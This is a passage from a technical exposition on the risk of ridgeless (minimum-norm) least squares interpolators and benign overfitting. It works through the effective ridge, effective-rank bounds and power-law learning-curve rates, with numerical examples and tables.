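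*The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2026) shows that the resemblance to a ridge fit extends beyond the risk. When n and p are of similar size, any function of the ridgeless coefficients that changes no faster than the coefficients do is close, with high probability, to its average under the substitute problem with penalty κ. For isotropic features, that problem reduces to the shrunken, noisy measurement (n/p)(β + z) from the last section.

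Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, treat the sample covariance as the true covariance multiplied by random noise. On average, they replace the noisy matrix by the true one and rescale the ridge penalty in exchange, a step that physicists call renormalisation. In the present notation, a penalty λ becomes

κ = λ + (1/n) Σ_i s_i(1 − ℓ_i).

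The sum is the input variance that the fit does not capture. It remains when λ is zero, so for p > n there is some shrinkage even without an explicit penalty.

### How closely the formula holds

Hastie and colleagues prove an additive error bound, which allows a deviation of C‖β‖²/n^(1/7). The factor n^(−1/7) is still about 0.5 at n = 100, and halving it requires 128 times as much data. They expect the true error to shrink like n^(−1/2), a rate they prove for ridge regression with a positive penalty. A more basic weakness is that an additive bound provides little information when the predicted risk is close to zero.

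Cheng and Montanari bound the relative error, so the ratio of the true risk to the predicted risk tends to one even when both vanish. For the ridgeless fit with p/n bounded and p/n − 1 bounded away from zero, their bound on the relative error in the bias is of order n^(−1/28). Halving this bound takes about 270 million times as much data, though they do not believe the exponent is sharp. Their simulations with Gaussian features and decaying spectra matched the predictions closely, including in ridgeless cases that their theorems do not cover.

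They also drop the requirement that p be comparable to n, and even allow infinitely many features. But they need Σ_i β_i²/s_i to be finite, which limits how much of the signal can lie in weak directions. They suspect this condition is an artifact of the proof.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed remove that condition and allow any signal with finite variance. Their relative bound also covers λ = 0, provided that the weak directions together hold enough variance and share it widely. They measure how widely by the ratio of the variance left after the first m eigenvalues to the next eigenvalue, which must be much larger than n for some suitable m. They recount that physicists and others had derived the same formula heuristically and checked it in simulations before these proofs. *The φ Curve* (2025) builds on these results to also predict the length of the fitted coefficient vector. For the noiseless ridgeless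 fit, that length follows from β̂ = Pβ, which gives ‖β̂‖² ≈ Σ_i ℓ_iβ_i².

### Signals with no preferred direction

Suppose the signal β has no special relation to the spectrum, for example because it points in a uniformly random direction. Then each β_i² is ‖β‖²/p on average. Hastie and colleagues call this the equidistributed case, and their limit for the bias is r²/(c₀γ²), where r² = ‖β‖².

The result takes two lines in terms of κ. The unlearned signal is

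U = (r²/p) Σ_i s_i(κ/(s_i + κ))² = (r²κ/p) Σ_i ℓ_i(1 − ℓ_i) = (r²κ/p)(n − Σ_i ℓ_i²).

Multiplying by A = n/(n − Σ_i ℓ_i²) cancels the last factor and leaves R ≈ r²κn/p = r²κ/γ, which equals r²/(c₀γ²). The null risk is (r²/p) Σ_i s_i. As a share of the null risk, the error is therefore

nκ/Σ_i s_i.

Averaging the exact risk βᵀΠΣΠβ over all directions of β gives (r²/p)E‖Πx₀‖², where x₀ is a new input. The error divided by the null risk is therefore the fraction of a new input's expected squared length that lies outside the span of the training inputs. The ratio nκ/Σ_i s_i approximates this fraction, so nκ is roughly the expected squared distance from a new input to that span.

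An n-dimensional row space can capture at most the variance of the n strongest directions, so the error share is at least Σ_{i>n} s_i/Σ_i s_i on every training set. For a signal of this kind, the error is therefore substantial when the spectrum has a heavy tail beyond its first n directions.

For a given total variance, the error is largest when all variances are equal. For fixed κ, the function s/(s + κ) is concave in s, so the sum Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ) is largest when the s_i are equal. An uneven spectrum has a smaller sum at the same κ, so κ must fall to bring the sum back up to n. The error share falls with κ, below its isotropic value of 1 − n/p. Uneven variances therefore reduce the error even for a signal that does not favour the strong directions, and they can reduce it more for a signal that does.

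### Ten strong directions and a thousand weak ones

Take n = 100 training examples and p = 1,010 features. Along ten directions the inputs have variance 1, and along the other thousand they have variance ε. The labels contain no noise, and the signal has variance 1, so the null risk is 1 whichever directions hold the signal. The budget equation is

10/(1 + κ) + 1000ε/(ε + κ) = 100,

and clearing the denominators turns it into κ² + (0.9 − 9ε)κ − 9.1ε = 0.

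At ε = 0.01 the solution is exactly κ = 0.1. Each strong direction has ℓ = 1/1.1 = 10/11, and each weak direction has ℓ = 0.01/0.11 = 1/11. The strong directions together account for about 9 of the 100 dimensions in the row space, and the weak ones account for the other 91.

If the signal lies entirely in the strong directions, the fit misses 1/11 of each relevant coefficient on average, so U = (1/11)² = 0.00826. The sum of the squared shares is 10 × 100/121 + 1000 × 1/121 = 16.5, so A = 1/(1 − 0.165) = 1.198. The predicted risk is 0.00826 × 1.198 = 0.0099, about 1% of the null risk.

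Ordinary regression on the ten strong features alone would recover the coefficients exactly, so the remaining 1% comes from the thousand irrelevant features. The minimum-norm rule uses them to fit a small part of the labels, as in the two-feature example.

If the spectrum stays the same but the signal moves into the weak directions, with its variance still equal to 1, the fit misses 10/11 of each coefficient, so U = 100/121 ≈ 0.826. The amplification factor does not change, because it does not depend on β. The risk is therefore 0.99, a hundred times larger than before, even though the inputs and number of samples are the same and the labels are still noiseless.

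The table repeats the calculation for four values of ε. Its last column gives the risk for a signal with equal squared coefficients in all 1,010 directions, again scaled to variance 1.

| Weak variance ε | Effective ridge κ | Amplification A | Risk, signal in strong directions | Risk, signal in weak directions | Risk, equal coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 1.22 | 0.00012 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
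| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For a signal in the strong directions, the risk rises from nearly zero to 90% of the null risk as the weak directions gain variance. Almost all of the change comes from the effective ridge κ, which grows from about a hundredth of the strong directions' variance to nine times that variance. The amplification factor falls slightly. At ε = 0.1, the thousand weak directions have a total variance of 100, or one unit per training example, so κ is close to 1 and the fit retains only about half of each strong coefficient.

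When the signal lies in the weak directions, the order reverses, and the risk is highest when the spectrum is most uneven. At ε = 0.001 the risk is 1.01, which exceeds the null risk even though the labels are clean. In the substitute problem of Cheng and Montanari, about 0.91 of this risk comes from the weak directions and the other 0.10 from the strong directions, whose true coefficients are zero. The fit gives the strong directions nonzero coefficients that help match the training labels, and these add error on new inputs, which vary a great deal along those directions. With isotropic features and clean labels, the risk cannot exceed the null risk.

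A version with a single strong direction has a closed form. *When predict can also explain*, a study of models of neural activity, applies the theory of Hastie and colleagues to one relevant variable of variance 1 and many irrelevant ones of equal variance. *When predict can also explain* includes observation noise, but the noiseless case also follows directly from the budget equation. If the irrelevant variables have variance ε, then κ ≈ ε(γ − 1), and the risk is approximately

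(κ/(1 + κ))² · γ/(γ − 1).

With ε = 0.01, this is under 1% of the null risk at γ = 10 but about 25% at γ = 101, where κ reaches 1. Features that each have little variance can therefore hide a strong one if there are enough of them.

Real signals usually have variance in directions on both sides of κ. The risk formula is a weighted sum over directions, so the risk of a mixed signal in the example is the average of the table entries, weighted by the share of the signal's variance in each group of directions. At ε = 0.01, a signal with 90% of its variance in the strong directions and 10% in the weak ones has a risk of 0.9 × 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, and more than 90% of that risk comes from the weak directions.

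## When is the covariance too spread out for the signal to be learned?

The effective ridge κ separates the directions that the minimum-norm fit learns from those it misses, but finding κ requires solving an equation involving every eigenvalue. Effective ranks give a quicker test because they are ratios of eigenvalue sums, and theorems that hold at finite n and p use them to bound the risk from above and below. If the total variance of the inputs is much larger than n times the variance along the strongest direction, the interpolator does about as badly as always predicting zero, wherever the signal lies and even if the labels are noiseless.

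### Two effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues describe the variance that remains after the k largest eigenvalues with two numbers:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)/s_{k+1}, R_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)²/Σ_{i>k} s_i².

If m equal eigenvalues remain, r_k and R_k both equal m. In general, r_k is the number of directions, each as strong as the strongest remaining one, that would have the same total variance as the remaining directions. R_k is the number of equal eigenvalues that would have the same sum and the same sum of squares as the remaining ones. They always satisfy 1 ≤ r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k², and R_k can be much larger than r_k. For example, one direction of variance 1 followed by 10,000 directions of variance 0.01 gives r_0 = 101 but R_0 ≈ 5,100.

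With isotropic features, r_k = R_k = p − k. If there are infinitely many eigenvalues, each half the one before, then r_k = 2 and R_k = 3 for every k, so the remaining spectrum looks short no matter how many strong directions one removes. With s_i = 1/i and 20,000 features, a few directions dominate but a long tail follows them, so r_0 is only about 10.5, while r_200 is about 925 and R_200 about 4,300.

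In the earlier example, with ten directions of variance 1 and a thousand of variance ε, r_0 = 10 + 1000ε and r_10 = R_10 = 1000.

### Separate bounds for signal and noise

The main result of Bartlett and colleagues, their Theorem 4, covers inputs of the form Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries and large values are about as rare as for a Gaussian. Let k* be the smallest k with r_k ≥ Cn, where C > 1 is a constant. If k* is less than a certain fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most

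c‖β‖²s₁ · max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

written here for Gaussian noise, with c another constant.

The first term bounds the error from the signal and depends on the spectrum through r_0/n. The second term comes from the label noise and is sharp up to constants, because the expected risk is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). If k* exceeds the allowed fraction of n, the noise alone makes the expected risk at least σ²/c. The proof of the signal term does not assume that some noise is always present.

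That proof is short. The matrix Π projects onto the null space of X, so ΠXᵀ = 0, and subtracting the sample covariance Σ̂ = XᵀX/n inside the bias changes nothing:

βᵀΠΣΠβ = βᵀΠ(Σ − Σ̂)Πβ ≤ ‖Σ − Σ̂‖ · ‖β‖².

The norm on the right is the largest error of the sample covariance in any direction. An inequality of Koltchinskii and Lounici bounds it by a constant times s₁ times the maximum in the theorem. The argument uses neither the labels nor k*, so the bound also holds for clean labels.

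The bound is often very loose, because it depends on β only through its length. The factor ‖β‖²s₁ is the null risk that a signal of this length would have if it lay entirely along the strongest direction. In the example with n = 100 and ε = 0.01, a signal of variance 1 in the strong directions has ‖β‖²s₁ = 1, so the bound is about 0.45 times the constant c, while the actual risk is about 0.01. If the same signal variance is in the weak directions instead, ‖β‖² rises to 100 and the bound exceeds 45, although the null risk is still 1.

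### Total variance far above n times the largest eigenvalue

Theorem 4 also contains a converse for Gaussian inputs with spread-out spectra, where r_0 is much larger than n. Once r_0/(n log(1 + r_0)) exceeds a constant, for any chosen length there is a β of that length for which the excess risk is at least a constant fraction of ‖β‖²s₁ with probability at least 1/4.

This result does not settle the noiseless case, because the theorem sets the noise variance to ‖β‖²s₁, as large as the strongest possible signal. In the proof, Bartlett and colleagues scale the largest eigenvalue to 1 and group the directions into blocks, each with total variance at least 1. A spread-out spectrum gives at least on the order of n log n blocks, and they consider signals with one common coefficient per block. If the interpolator could learn these signals from noisy labels, a procedure that adds its own noise could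 learn them from clean labels rounded to a fine grid. But n rounded labels carry too little information to distinguish so many signals. This counting argument fails for exact labels, which have unlimited digits.

Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp (2020), in *Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression*, prove a converse that does cover clean labels. They require the label to have a variance and rare large values, but they do not require it to contain noise. If r_0 exceeds a large enough multiple of n, then with probability at least 1 − ce^{−c′n}, for constants c and c′, the risk R(β̂) satisfies

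|R(β̂)/R(0) − 1| ≤ C√(n/r_0),

where R(0) is the risk of predicting zero. With σ² = 0 the two risks are the noiseless excess risk and the null risk. The bound holds for any signal, including one that lies entirely along the strongest direction.

The square root comes from the triangle inequality, which implies that the square roots of the risk and the null risk differ by at most √(β̂ᵀΣβ̂), the typical size of the interpolator's predictions on new inputs. That size is at most √s₁‖β̂‖, and ‖β̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. When r_0 is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal squared lengths, about Σ_i s_i = s₁r_0, so XXᵀ is close to s₁r_0 times the identity. Since ‖y‖² is about n times the null risk, s₁‖β̂‖² is about n/r_0 times the null risk. New inputs are nearly perpendicular to the training inputs, so the fitted function is close to zero almost everywhere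 except at the training points.

The risk formula gives a sharper version, at least where it is accurate. Since every s_i lies between 0 and s₁, the budget equation Σ_i s_i/(s_i + κ) = n implies

r_0/n − 1 ≤ κ/s₁ ≤ r_0/n.

The share of its coefficient that even the strongest direction retains, s₁/(s₁ + κ), is therefore at most n/r_0. Every direction loses at least a fraction 1 − n/r_0 of its coefficient, and the amplification factor A is at most 1/(1 − n/r_0). It follows that

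(1 − n/r_0)² ≤ risk/null risk ≤ 1/(1 − n/r_0).

At r_0 = 10n the risk lies between 81% and 111% of the null risk, and at r_0 = 100n between 98% and 101%.

A small r_0 does not guarantee that the signal can be learned. In the example with ε = 0.001, r_0 is 11, far below n = 100, but the risk for a signal in the weak directions is still 1.01 times the null risk. Bunea and colleagues stress that no condition on the effective rank alone ensures good prediction, because it also depends on how the label relates to the features.

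### The error direction by direction

A more precise bound has to follow the signal through the spectrum. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, split the directions into a head, the k strongest, and a tail, all the others. Let

τ_k = (1/n) Σ_{i>k} s_i

be the tail's total variance per training example. If k is at most a small fraction of n, the features are independent and r_k is at least a large multiple of n, then with high probability the bias of the interpolator is at most a constant times

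Σ_{i>k} s_iβ_i² + Σ_{i≤k} s_iβ_i² (τ_k/s_i)².

The first sum is the full variance of the tail signal, so the bound counts that signal as lost. In the head, each direction contributes its signal variance multiplied by (τ_k/s_i)². When s_i is much larger than τ_k, the ratio τ_k/s_i is close to τ_k/(s_i + τ_k), the share of β_i that a ridge penalty of τ_k removes. The head therefore behaves as if it were fitted with that penalty.

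Unlike the signal term of Theorem 4, this bound does not multiply the length of β by the largest eigenvalue. When the signal lies in the strong directions and ε = 0.01, τ_10 is 0.1 and the expression equals 0.01, compared with a predicted risk of 0.0099.

Tsigler and Bartlett also prove a lower bound on the bias. It involves no noise, so it applies directly to clean labels. They keep the sizes of the true coefficients but draw their signs at random, and show that the bias averaged over the signs is at least a constant times

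Σ_i s_iβ_i² (τ_k/(s_i + τ_k))².

If k is the first position at which r_k exceeds bn, for some b ≥ 1, the upper expression is at most (1 + b)² times the lower one, so the two bounds agree up to constants.

The random signs remove the cross terms between directions, leaving a bias of Σ_i β_i²(ΠΣΠ)_ii, where each diagonal entry (ΠΣΠ)_ii is at least s_iΠ_ii². The derivation of κ gives Π_ii = 1/(1 + s_iq_i), where q_i = z_iᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹z_i. The tail keeps the eigenvalues of K₋ᵢ above a constant times nτ_k, and ‖z_i‖² is about n, so q_i is at most a constant divided by τ_k. The fit therefore misses at least a fraction of order τ_k/(s_i + τ_k) of β_i.

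A lower bound averaged over signs does not rule out a smaller risk for some particular signal. For Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, prove a lower bound on the expected risk for the given β that matches their upper bound up to constants. The best place to split the spectrum is k*, as in Theorem 4. Their condition for benign overfitting depends on both the spectrum and the signal.

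The same two-part bound follows from the risk formula in a few lines. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, split the spectrum where the eigenvalues fall below κ. The formula weights each signal component by (κ/(s_i + κ))², which is at most (κ/s_i)² in the head and at most 1 in the tail. Each of these bounds is at most four times the actual weight. The derivation requires (1/n)Σ_i ℓ_i² to stay below 1 by a fixed margin, which keeps the amplification factor bounded.

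Splitting at k treats the transition from learned to unlearned signal as sharp, but in the formula it is gradual. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* writes the unlearned signal U as a weighted average over many cutoffs, where each cutoff contributes the total signal variance s_iβ_i² in all directions weaker than it. The weights fall off quickly on either side of κ. The paper proves that a change in the problem can alter U only by moving signal variance across the cutoffs near κ or by shifting κ itself. Rearranging signal among directions far below κ has almost no effect, because the fit misses that signal either way.

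The paper also bounds how much U changes when the spectrum is uncertain. If every eigenvalue changes by a factor of at most e^δ, and the signal variance in each direction by a factor of at most e^η, then U changes by a factor of at most e^{4δ+η}. For example, if the eigenvalues are uncertain by 5% and the signal variances are fixed, U can change by at most about 22%. These bounds hold exactly for the formula, and they carry over to the actual risk wherever the formula approximates it well.

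### Why the tail acts as a ridge

Write X_h for the columns of X that belong to the head and X_t for the columns that belong to the tail. The matrix in the formula for β̂ is then a sum,

XXᵀ = X_hX_hᵀ + X_tX_tᵀ.

Each entry of X_tX_tᵀ is the inner product of the tail parts of two training inputs. On the diagonal, an input meets itself, and the entry is close to the total tail variance nτ_k. Off the diagonal, the tail parts of two different inputs have an inner product with mean zero and standard deviation √(Σ_{i>k} s_i²). If the tail is long and fairly flat, these entries are small, and X_tX_tᵀ is close to nτ_kI. The fitted head coefficients are then

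β̂_h ≈ X_hᵀ(X_hX_hᵀ + nτ_kI)⁻¹y,

which is ridge regression on the head features alone, with penalty τ_k.

With high probability, the relative error in approximating X_tX_tᵀ by nτ_kI is at most a constant times n/r_k + √(n/R_k), where r_k and R_k are the effective ranks. Since R_k ≥ r_k, the approximation is good when r_k is much larger than n. In the example, with a thousand weak directions and 100 samples, it is still rough, and the eigenvalues of X_tX_tᵀ range from about 0.47 to 1.73 times nτ_k. Even so, τ_10 = 10ε is close to the effective ridge κ. For the four values of ε, τ_10 is 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, while κ is 0.010, 0.1, 0.95 and 9.1.

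Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this effect "self-induced regularization". A ridge penalty normally stops a model from fitting the training labels exactly, but here the model still fits them because, on the training inputs, the tail part X_tβ̂_t equals the residual y − X_hβ̂_h left by the ridge fit in the head. Lecué and Shang base their proofs on this decomposition of β̂ into a ridge estimator on the head and an overfitting component on the tail.

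With noisy labels, most of the residual is noise, and fitting it with the tail features does little harm. On a new input, the tail features take values almost unrelated to the training inputs, so the fitted residual adds only a small random error. The variance of this error is about n/R_k times the mean squared residual, which explains the term n/R_{k*} in Theorem 4. The other term, k*/n, is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy labels.

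With clean labels, the residual consists of all the signal in the tail and the part of the head signal that the ridge shrinks away. The tail coefficients reproduce this signal on the training inputs but not on new ones. In the example at ε = 0.01, with the signal in the strong directions, only about 8% of the noiseless risk comes from the random error that the tail adds to new predictions. The rest comes from errors in the head coefficients.

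### Hiding noise and keeping signal

A long, flat tail limits the harm from label noise, but its total variance sets the penalty that shrinks the estimated signal. For the earlier example, with n = 100 and a signal of variance 1 in the ten strong directions, the table compares the predicted noiseless risk with the bounds, leaving out their constants. For the Tsigler and Bartlett bound, the table uses the better of two splits, after the tenth direction or before the first. The last column gives the extra risk from label noise, A − 1, in units of σ².

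| Weak variance ε | r_0 | Noiseless risk | Tsigler and Bartlett's bound | Signal term of Bartlett and colleagues | Noise cost per σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.00012 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 0.27 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 0.90 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.11 |

As the weak directions gain variance, the risk from label noise halves while the noiseless risk rises. With clean labels, the smallest ε is always best for this signal. With label noise of variance 1, a little more variance in the weak directions lowers the total risk, from 0.218 at ε = 0.001 to 0.208 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 the total is about 0.40.

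Bartlett and colleagues describe the same tension in terms of eigenvalue decay. Keeping the noise term small requires eigenvalues that decay slowly, so that many directions share the tail, but keeping the signal term small requires the sum of the eigenvalues to be small compared with n. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, they call a sequence of covariances benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero.

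The two requirements are compatible, because the risk from noise depends mainly on how many directions share the tail, while the shrinkage depends mainly on their total variance. Suppose the tail at ε = 0.01 keeps its total variance of 10 but spreads it over 100,000 directions instead of 1,000. The risk from noise falls from 0.20 to about 0.09, and most of what remains is the unavoidable error from estimating ten strong coefficients. The noiseless risk rises only slightly, from 0.0099 to about 0.011. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard a very large but finite number of weak directions as the typical setting for benign overfitting. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed spectrum, only a narrow range of decay rates allows it.

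Without noise, two of the three conditions are unnecessary, because k*/n and n/R_{k*} bound only the variance, which is zero when σ² = 0. If ‖β‖²s₁ stays bounded, r_0/n → 0 is then enough for the excess risk to vanish. For example, suppose each eigenvalue is half the one before. Then r_k = 2 for every k, so k* does not exist and any label noise adds at least a constant multiple of σ² to the excess risk. But r_0/n = 2/n, so the noiseless risk tends to zero as n grows.

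For one family of spectra, Bartlett and colleagues work out exactly what noise adds to the requirements. Take eigenvalues that decay exponentially and add a constant floor ε_n to the first p_n of them, with all later eigenvalues zero. This spectrum is benign if and only if three things hold:

- p_n grows faster than n;
- the total variance of the floor, p_nε_n, grows more slowly than n;
- p_nε_n/n is not exponentially small in n.

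Only the second condition matters for clean labels. The other two ensure that the floor has enough directions and enough variance to absorb the noise. If the floor is exponentially small, the interpolator has to fit the noise with the decaying directions instead, and k* becomes comparable to n.

Even the condition r_0/n → 0 is stronger than necessary for learning a particular signal. If the example instead has fifty strong directions and the thousand weak ones have variance 0.0001, r_0 is about 50, half of n. The formula then gives an excess risk from noise of 1.1σ², so fitting the noise more than doubles the error on a new noisy label. With clean labels and the signal in the strong directions, the same formula gives a risk below a hundred-thousandth of the null risk. This signal can be learned because τ_50 = 0.001 is tiny compared with the variance of the directions that carry it.

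The signal can also stay above the effective ridge when every new feature adds variance to the tail, provided the variance along the strong directions grows too. Bunea and colleagues study an example, the factor regression model, in which a few hidden factors (K < n) drive both the features and the label, and each feature has its own independent error. Adding features adds tail variance, but it also adds measurements of the factors, so the leading eigenvalues grow.

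Bunea and colleagues define ξ as the ratio of the weakest factor's eigenvalue to the largest variance of the feature errors. When the error variances are comparable across features, their bound on the bias is of order ‖β_z‖²p/(nξ), where β_z is the vector of factor coefficients. If every factor affects a fixed share of the features, ξ grows in proportion to the number of features p, so the bound is of order ‖β_z‖²/n regardless of p. If instead each feature measures only one of K factors, and each factor has the same number of features, ξ grows like p/K, and the bias vanishes when n is much larger than K². The earlier bound of Bartlett and colleagues can diverge in these models even though prediction is consistent.

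The factor model is not strictly noiseless, even if the label is an exact function of the factors, because the features measure the factors with error. The part of the label that the features cannot predict acts as noise. If the features measure the factors exactly, the interpolator makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on the hidden factors. With clean labels and K < n, these predictions are exact for any number of features.

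## Does the error vanish as more data arrive?

For most spectra, the noiseless error vanishes as n grows if the input distribution and the signal stay fixed. The effective ridge κ, the variance level that separates learned from unlearned directions, then falls towards zero, and the fit learns one direction after another. If the number of features grows along with n, κ can stay as large as the variance of most directions, and the error can settle at a constant share of the null risk.

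If the problem is fixed and has a finite number of features p, the error is exactly zero once the sample size n reaches p. The harder case has infinitely many features with a finite total variance, and kernel methods are the standard example. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that returns the inner product of the feature vectors of two inputs, and these vectors may be infinitely long. The minimum-norm interpolator can be computed from these inner products alone, without writing out the features. The risk formula R ≈ U × A (unlearned signal times amplification factor) still holds, with sums over infinitely many directions.

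### A fixed power-law spectrum

Let s_i = i^(−a) with a > 1, so that the total variance is finite. The budget equation for κ becomes

Σ_i 1/(1 + κi^a) = n.

When n is large, κ is small and the terms change slowly with i, so an integral approximates the sum. Substituting u = κ^(1/a)x gives

∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + κx^a) = κ^(−1/a) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^a) = κ^(−1/a) · (π/a)/sin(π/a).

Setting this equal to n yields

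κ = ((π/a)/sin(π/a))^a · n^(−a).

The effective ridge therefore falls at the same rate as the n-th eigenvalue, n^(−a), but remains larger by a constant factor. For a = 2 the factor is π²/4, about 2.5, and the fit retains more than half of the coefficient in each of the first 0.64n directions.

The amplification factor follows from an integration by parts. Treat the retained share ℓ = 1/(1 + κx^a) as a function of x. Its derivative satisfies −xℓ′ = aℓ(1 − ℓ), so

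n = ∫ ℓ dx = −∫ xℓ′ dx = a ∫ ℓ(1 − ℓ) dx.

The boundary terms vanish because a > 1, so the sum of ℓ_i(1 − ℓ_i) is close to n/a. Since the ℓ_i add up to n, the amplification factor is A = n/Σ_i ℓ_i(1 − ℓ_i), which tends to a.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) derived this limit in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* while studying label noise. They showed that the predicted error on new noisy labels tends to aσ². Of this, σ² is unavoidable, so noise leaves an excess risk of (a − 1)σ² that more data cannot remove. Their simulations with Gaussian features at n = 1,024 came close to the predicted limit over a range of a. With clean labels, the same factor multiplies an unlearned signal that shrinks to zero, so the error vanishes.

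When a = 2 and the signal has equal coefficients in every direction, the error as a share of the null risk is nκ/Σ_i s_i. Since nκ = π²/(4n) and the eigenvalues sum to π²/6, the share is 1.5/n, or 1.5% at n = 100. No n-dimensional row space could bring it below about 0.6/n, the share of the variance outside the n highest-variance directions.

The error still vanishes when the eigenvalues decay more slowly, but it needs far more data. At a = 1.1 the formula gives an error share of about 1.2n^(−0.1), which is 76% at n = 100 and 30% at a million examples. Decay this slow occurs with the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w) with width w. Mallinar and colleagues note that its eigenvalues decay like i^(−(d+1)/d) on d-dimensional inputs, which gives a = 1.1 at d = 10.

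### The rate depends on where the signal lies

Suppose the signal variance in direction i is s_iβ_i² = i^(−b) with b > 1. The fit mostly misses directions beyond about the n-th, and these contribute order n^(1−b) to the unlearned signal U. In earlier directions, the fit misses a fraction of about κ/s_i = κi^a, so they contribute about κ² Σ_{i<n} i^(2a−b). If b < 2a + 1, the last terms dominate the sum, and this contribution is also of order n^(1−b). If b > 2a + 1, the sum converges to a constant, and the contribution is of order κ², or n^(−2a). Since A is bounded, the noiseless risk falls as n to the power −min(b − 1, 2a).

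Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, state this result with a "source" parameter r that measures how strongly the signal favours the high-variance directions. In their notation b = 1 + 2ar, and the error falls as n^(−2a·min(r, 1)). Once r reaches 1, concentrating the signal further no longer makes the error fall at a faster rate, because the implicit penalty κ shrinks even the strongest coefficient. This limit is called saturation. For a = 2, even a signal that lies entirely along the first direction has an error of about 12/n⁴.

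The table gives the predicted error for a = 2 as a share of the null risk.

| Signal variance in direction i | Rate | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1.5) | n^(−0.5) | 16% | 5.1% |
| i^(−2), equal coefficients | n^(−1) | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| i^(−3) | n^(−2) | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| i^(−6), saturated | n^(−4) | 0.00002% | 0.000000002% |

The derivation by Cui and colleagues is not fully rigorous, because it relies on a theorem that assumes p/n stays bounded, whereas they send p to infinity first and then n. But their predicted curves closely match their simulations, which use Gaussian features cut off at 10,000 dimensions.

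Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a linear layer trained on frozen features whose eigenvalues decay like j^(−(1+α)). In the overparameterised regime, where n is below the number of features, Levi gives an error proportional to n^(−α), which is the equal-coefficient rate n^(−(a−1)) with a = 1 + α. The labels are slightly noisy, but the error in this regime comes mainly from bias. Levi puts the alignment between signal and spectrum into a prefactor, but the calculation above shows that alignment can also change the exponent.

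### Spectra that decay too fast

The error of a fixed problem vanishes whenever A stays bounded, because κ tends to zero and U tends to zero with it. But for some spectra, A grows without limit. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) classifies fixed spectra by the limit of k/r_k, where r_k is the effective rank of the variance left after the k largest eigenvalues. A tends to 1 if this ratio tends to zero, tends to a constant above 1 if the ratio tends to a positive constant, and grows without limit if the ratio does. For the power law, k/r_k tends to a − 1, which agrees with the finite limit of A found above.

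When each eigenvalue is half the one before, r_k is always 2 and A is about 0.69n. Clean labels then give a vanishing error only if U falls faster than 1/n. U does so for any coefficient vector of finite length, because r_0/n → 0 already guarantees a vanishing error for such a vector. If the signal's variance instead decays like i^(−1.5), U is about 2/√n, so the formula predicts a risk that grows like √n and reaches about five times the null risk at n = 100, although every label is exact. This signal is extremely mismatched to the features, since its coefficients β_i grow exponentially along the spectrum. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²), also decay faster than any power law, and Mallinar and colleagues find that A grows without limit for this kernel.

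### From the noiseless rate to the noisy one

Real labels usually contain some noise, so it matters how long the noiseless rate remains visible. For a power-law spectrum the excess risk without a ridge penalty is roughly

constant × n^(−2a·min(r,1)) + (a − 1)σ².

The second term hardly depends on n. A learning curve therefore falls at the noiseless rate, as if the labels were clean, until the two terms are equal, and then flattens. Cui and colleagues place this crossover at n of order σ^(−1/(a·min(r,1))). In the example with a = 2, equal coefficients and a signal of variance 1, the excess risk is 1.5/n + σ². The noise term becomes the larger one at about 150 examples if the noise has 1% of the signal's variance, and at about 15,000 if it has 0.01%.

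Tuning the ridge penalty for each sample size keeps the learning curve falling after the crossover, but more slowly. Its exponent changes from 2a·min(r, 1) to 2a·min(r, 1)/(1 + 2a·min(r, 1)), so in the example the rate changes from 1/n to 1/√n. Statisticians had established the slower exponent, while physicists had reported the faster one with supporting simulations, and some attributed the gap to the difference between worst-case and typical-case analysis. Cui and colleagues resolved the discrepancy by showing that the two groups had studied different noise levels and that both exponents can appear along one learning curve.

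The review *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that kernel interpolation cannot generalise when the input dimension is fixed. This holds for noisy labels, where the excess risk levels off at a height proportional to the noise variance σ². With clean labels and a power-law spectrum, that height is zero, so the conclusion does not apply.

Cui and colleagues tested the rates on three data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST, even against odd), clothing images (Fashion MNIST, 14,702 T-shirts and coats) and the critical temperatures of 21,263 superconductors. They estimated a and r from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and the labels, then compared the resulting slopes with measured learning curves. The first four columns of the table give their settings and estimates, and the last two follow from the estimates.

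| Data set | Kernel | a | r | Noiseless exponent 2ar | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | degree-5 polynomial | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 8 times as much |
| MNIST | degree-5 polynomial | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 7 times as much |
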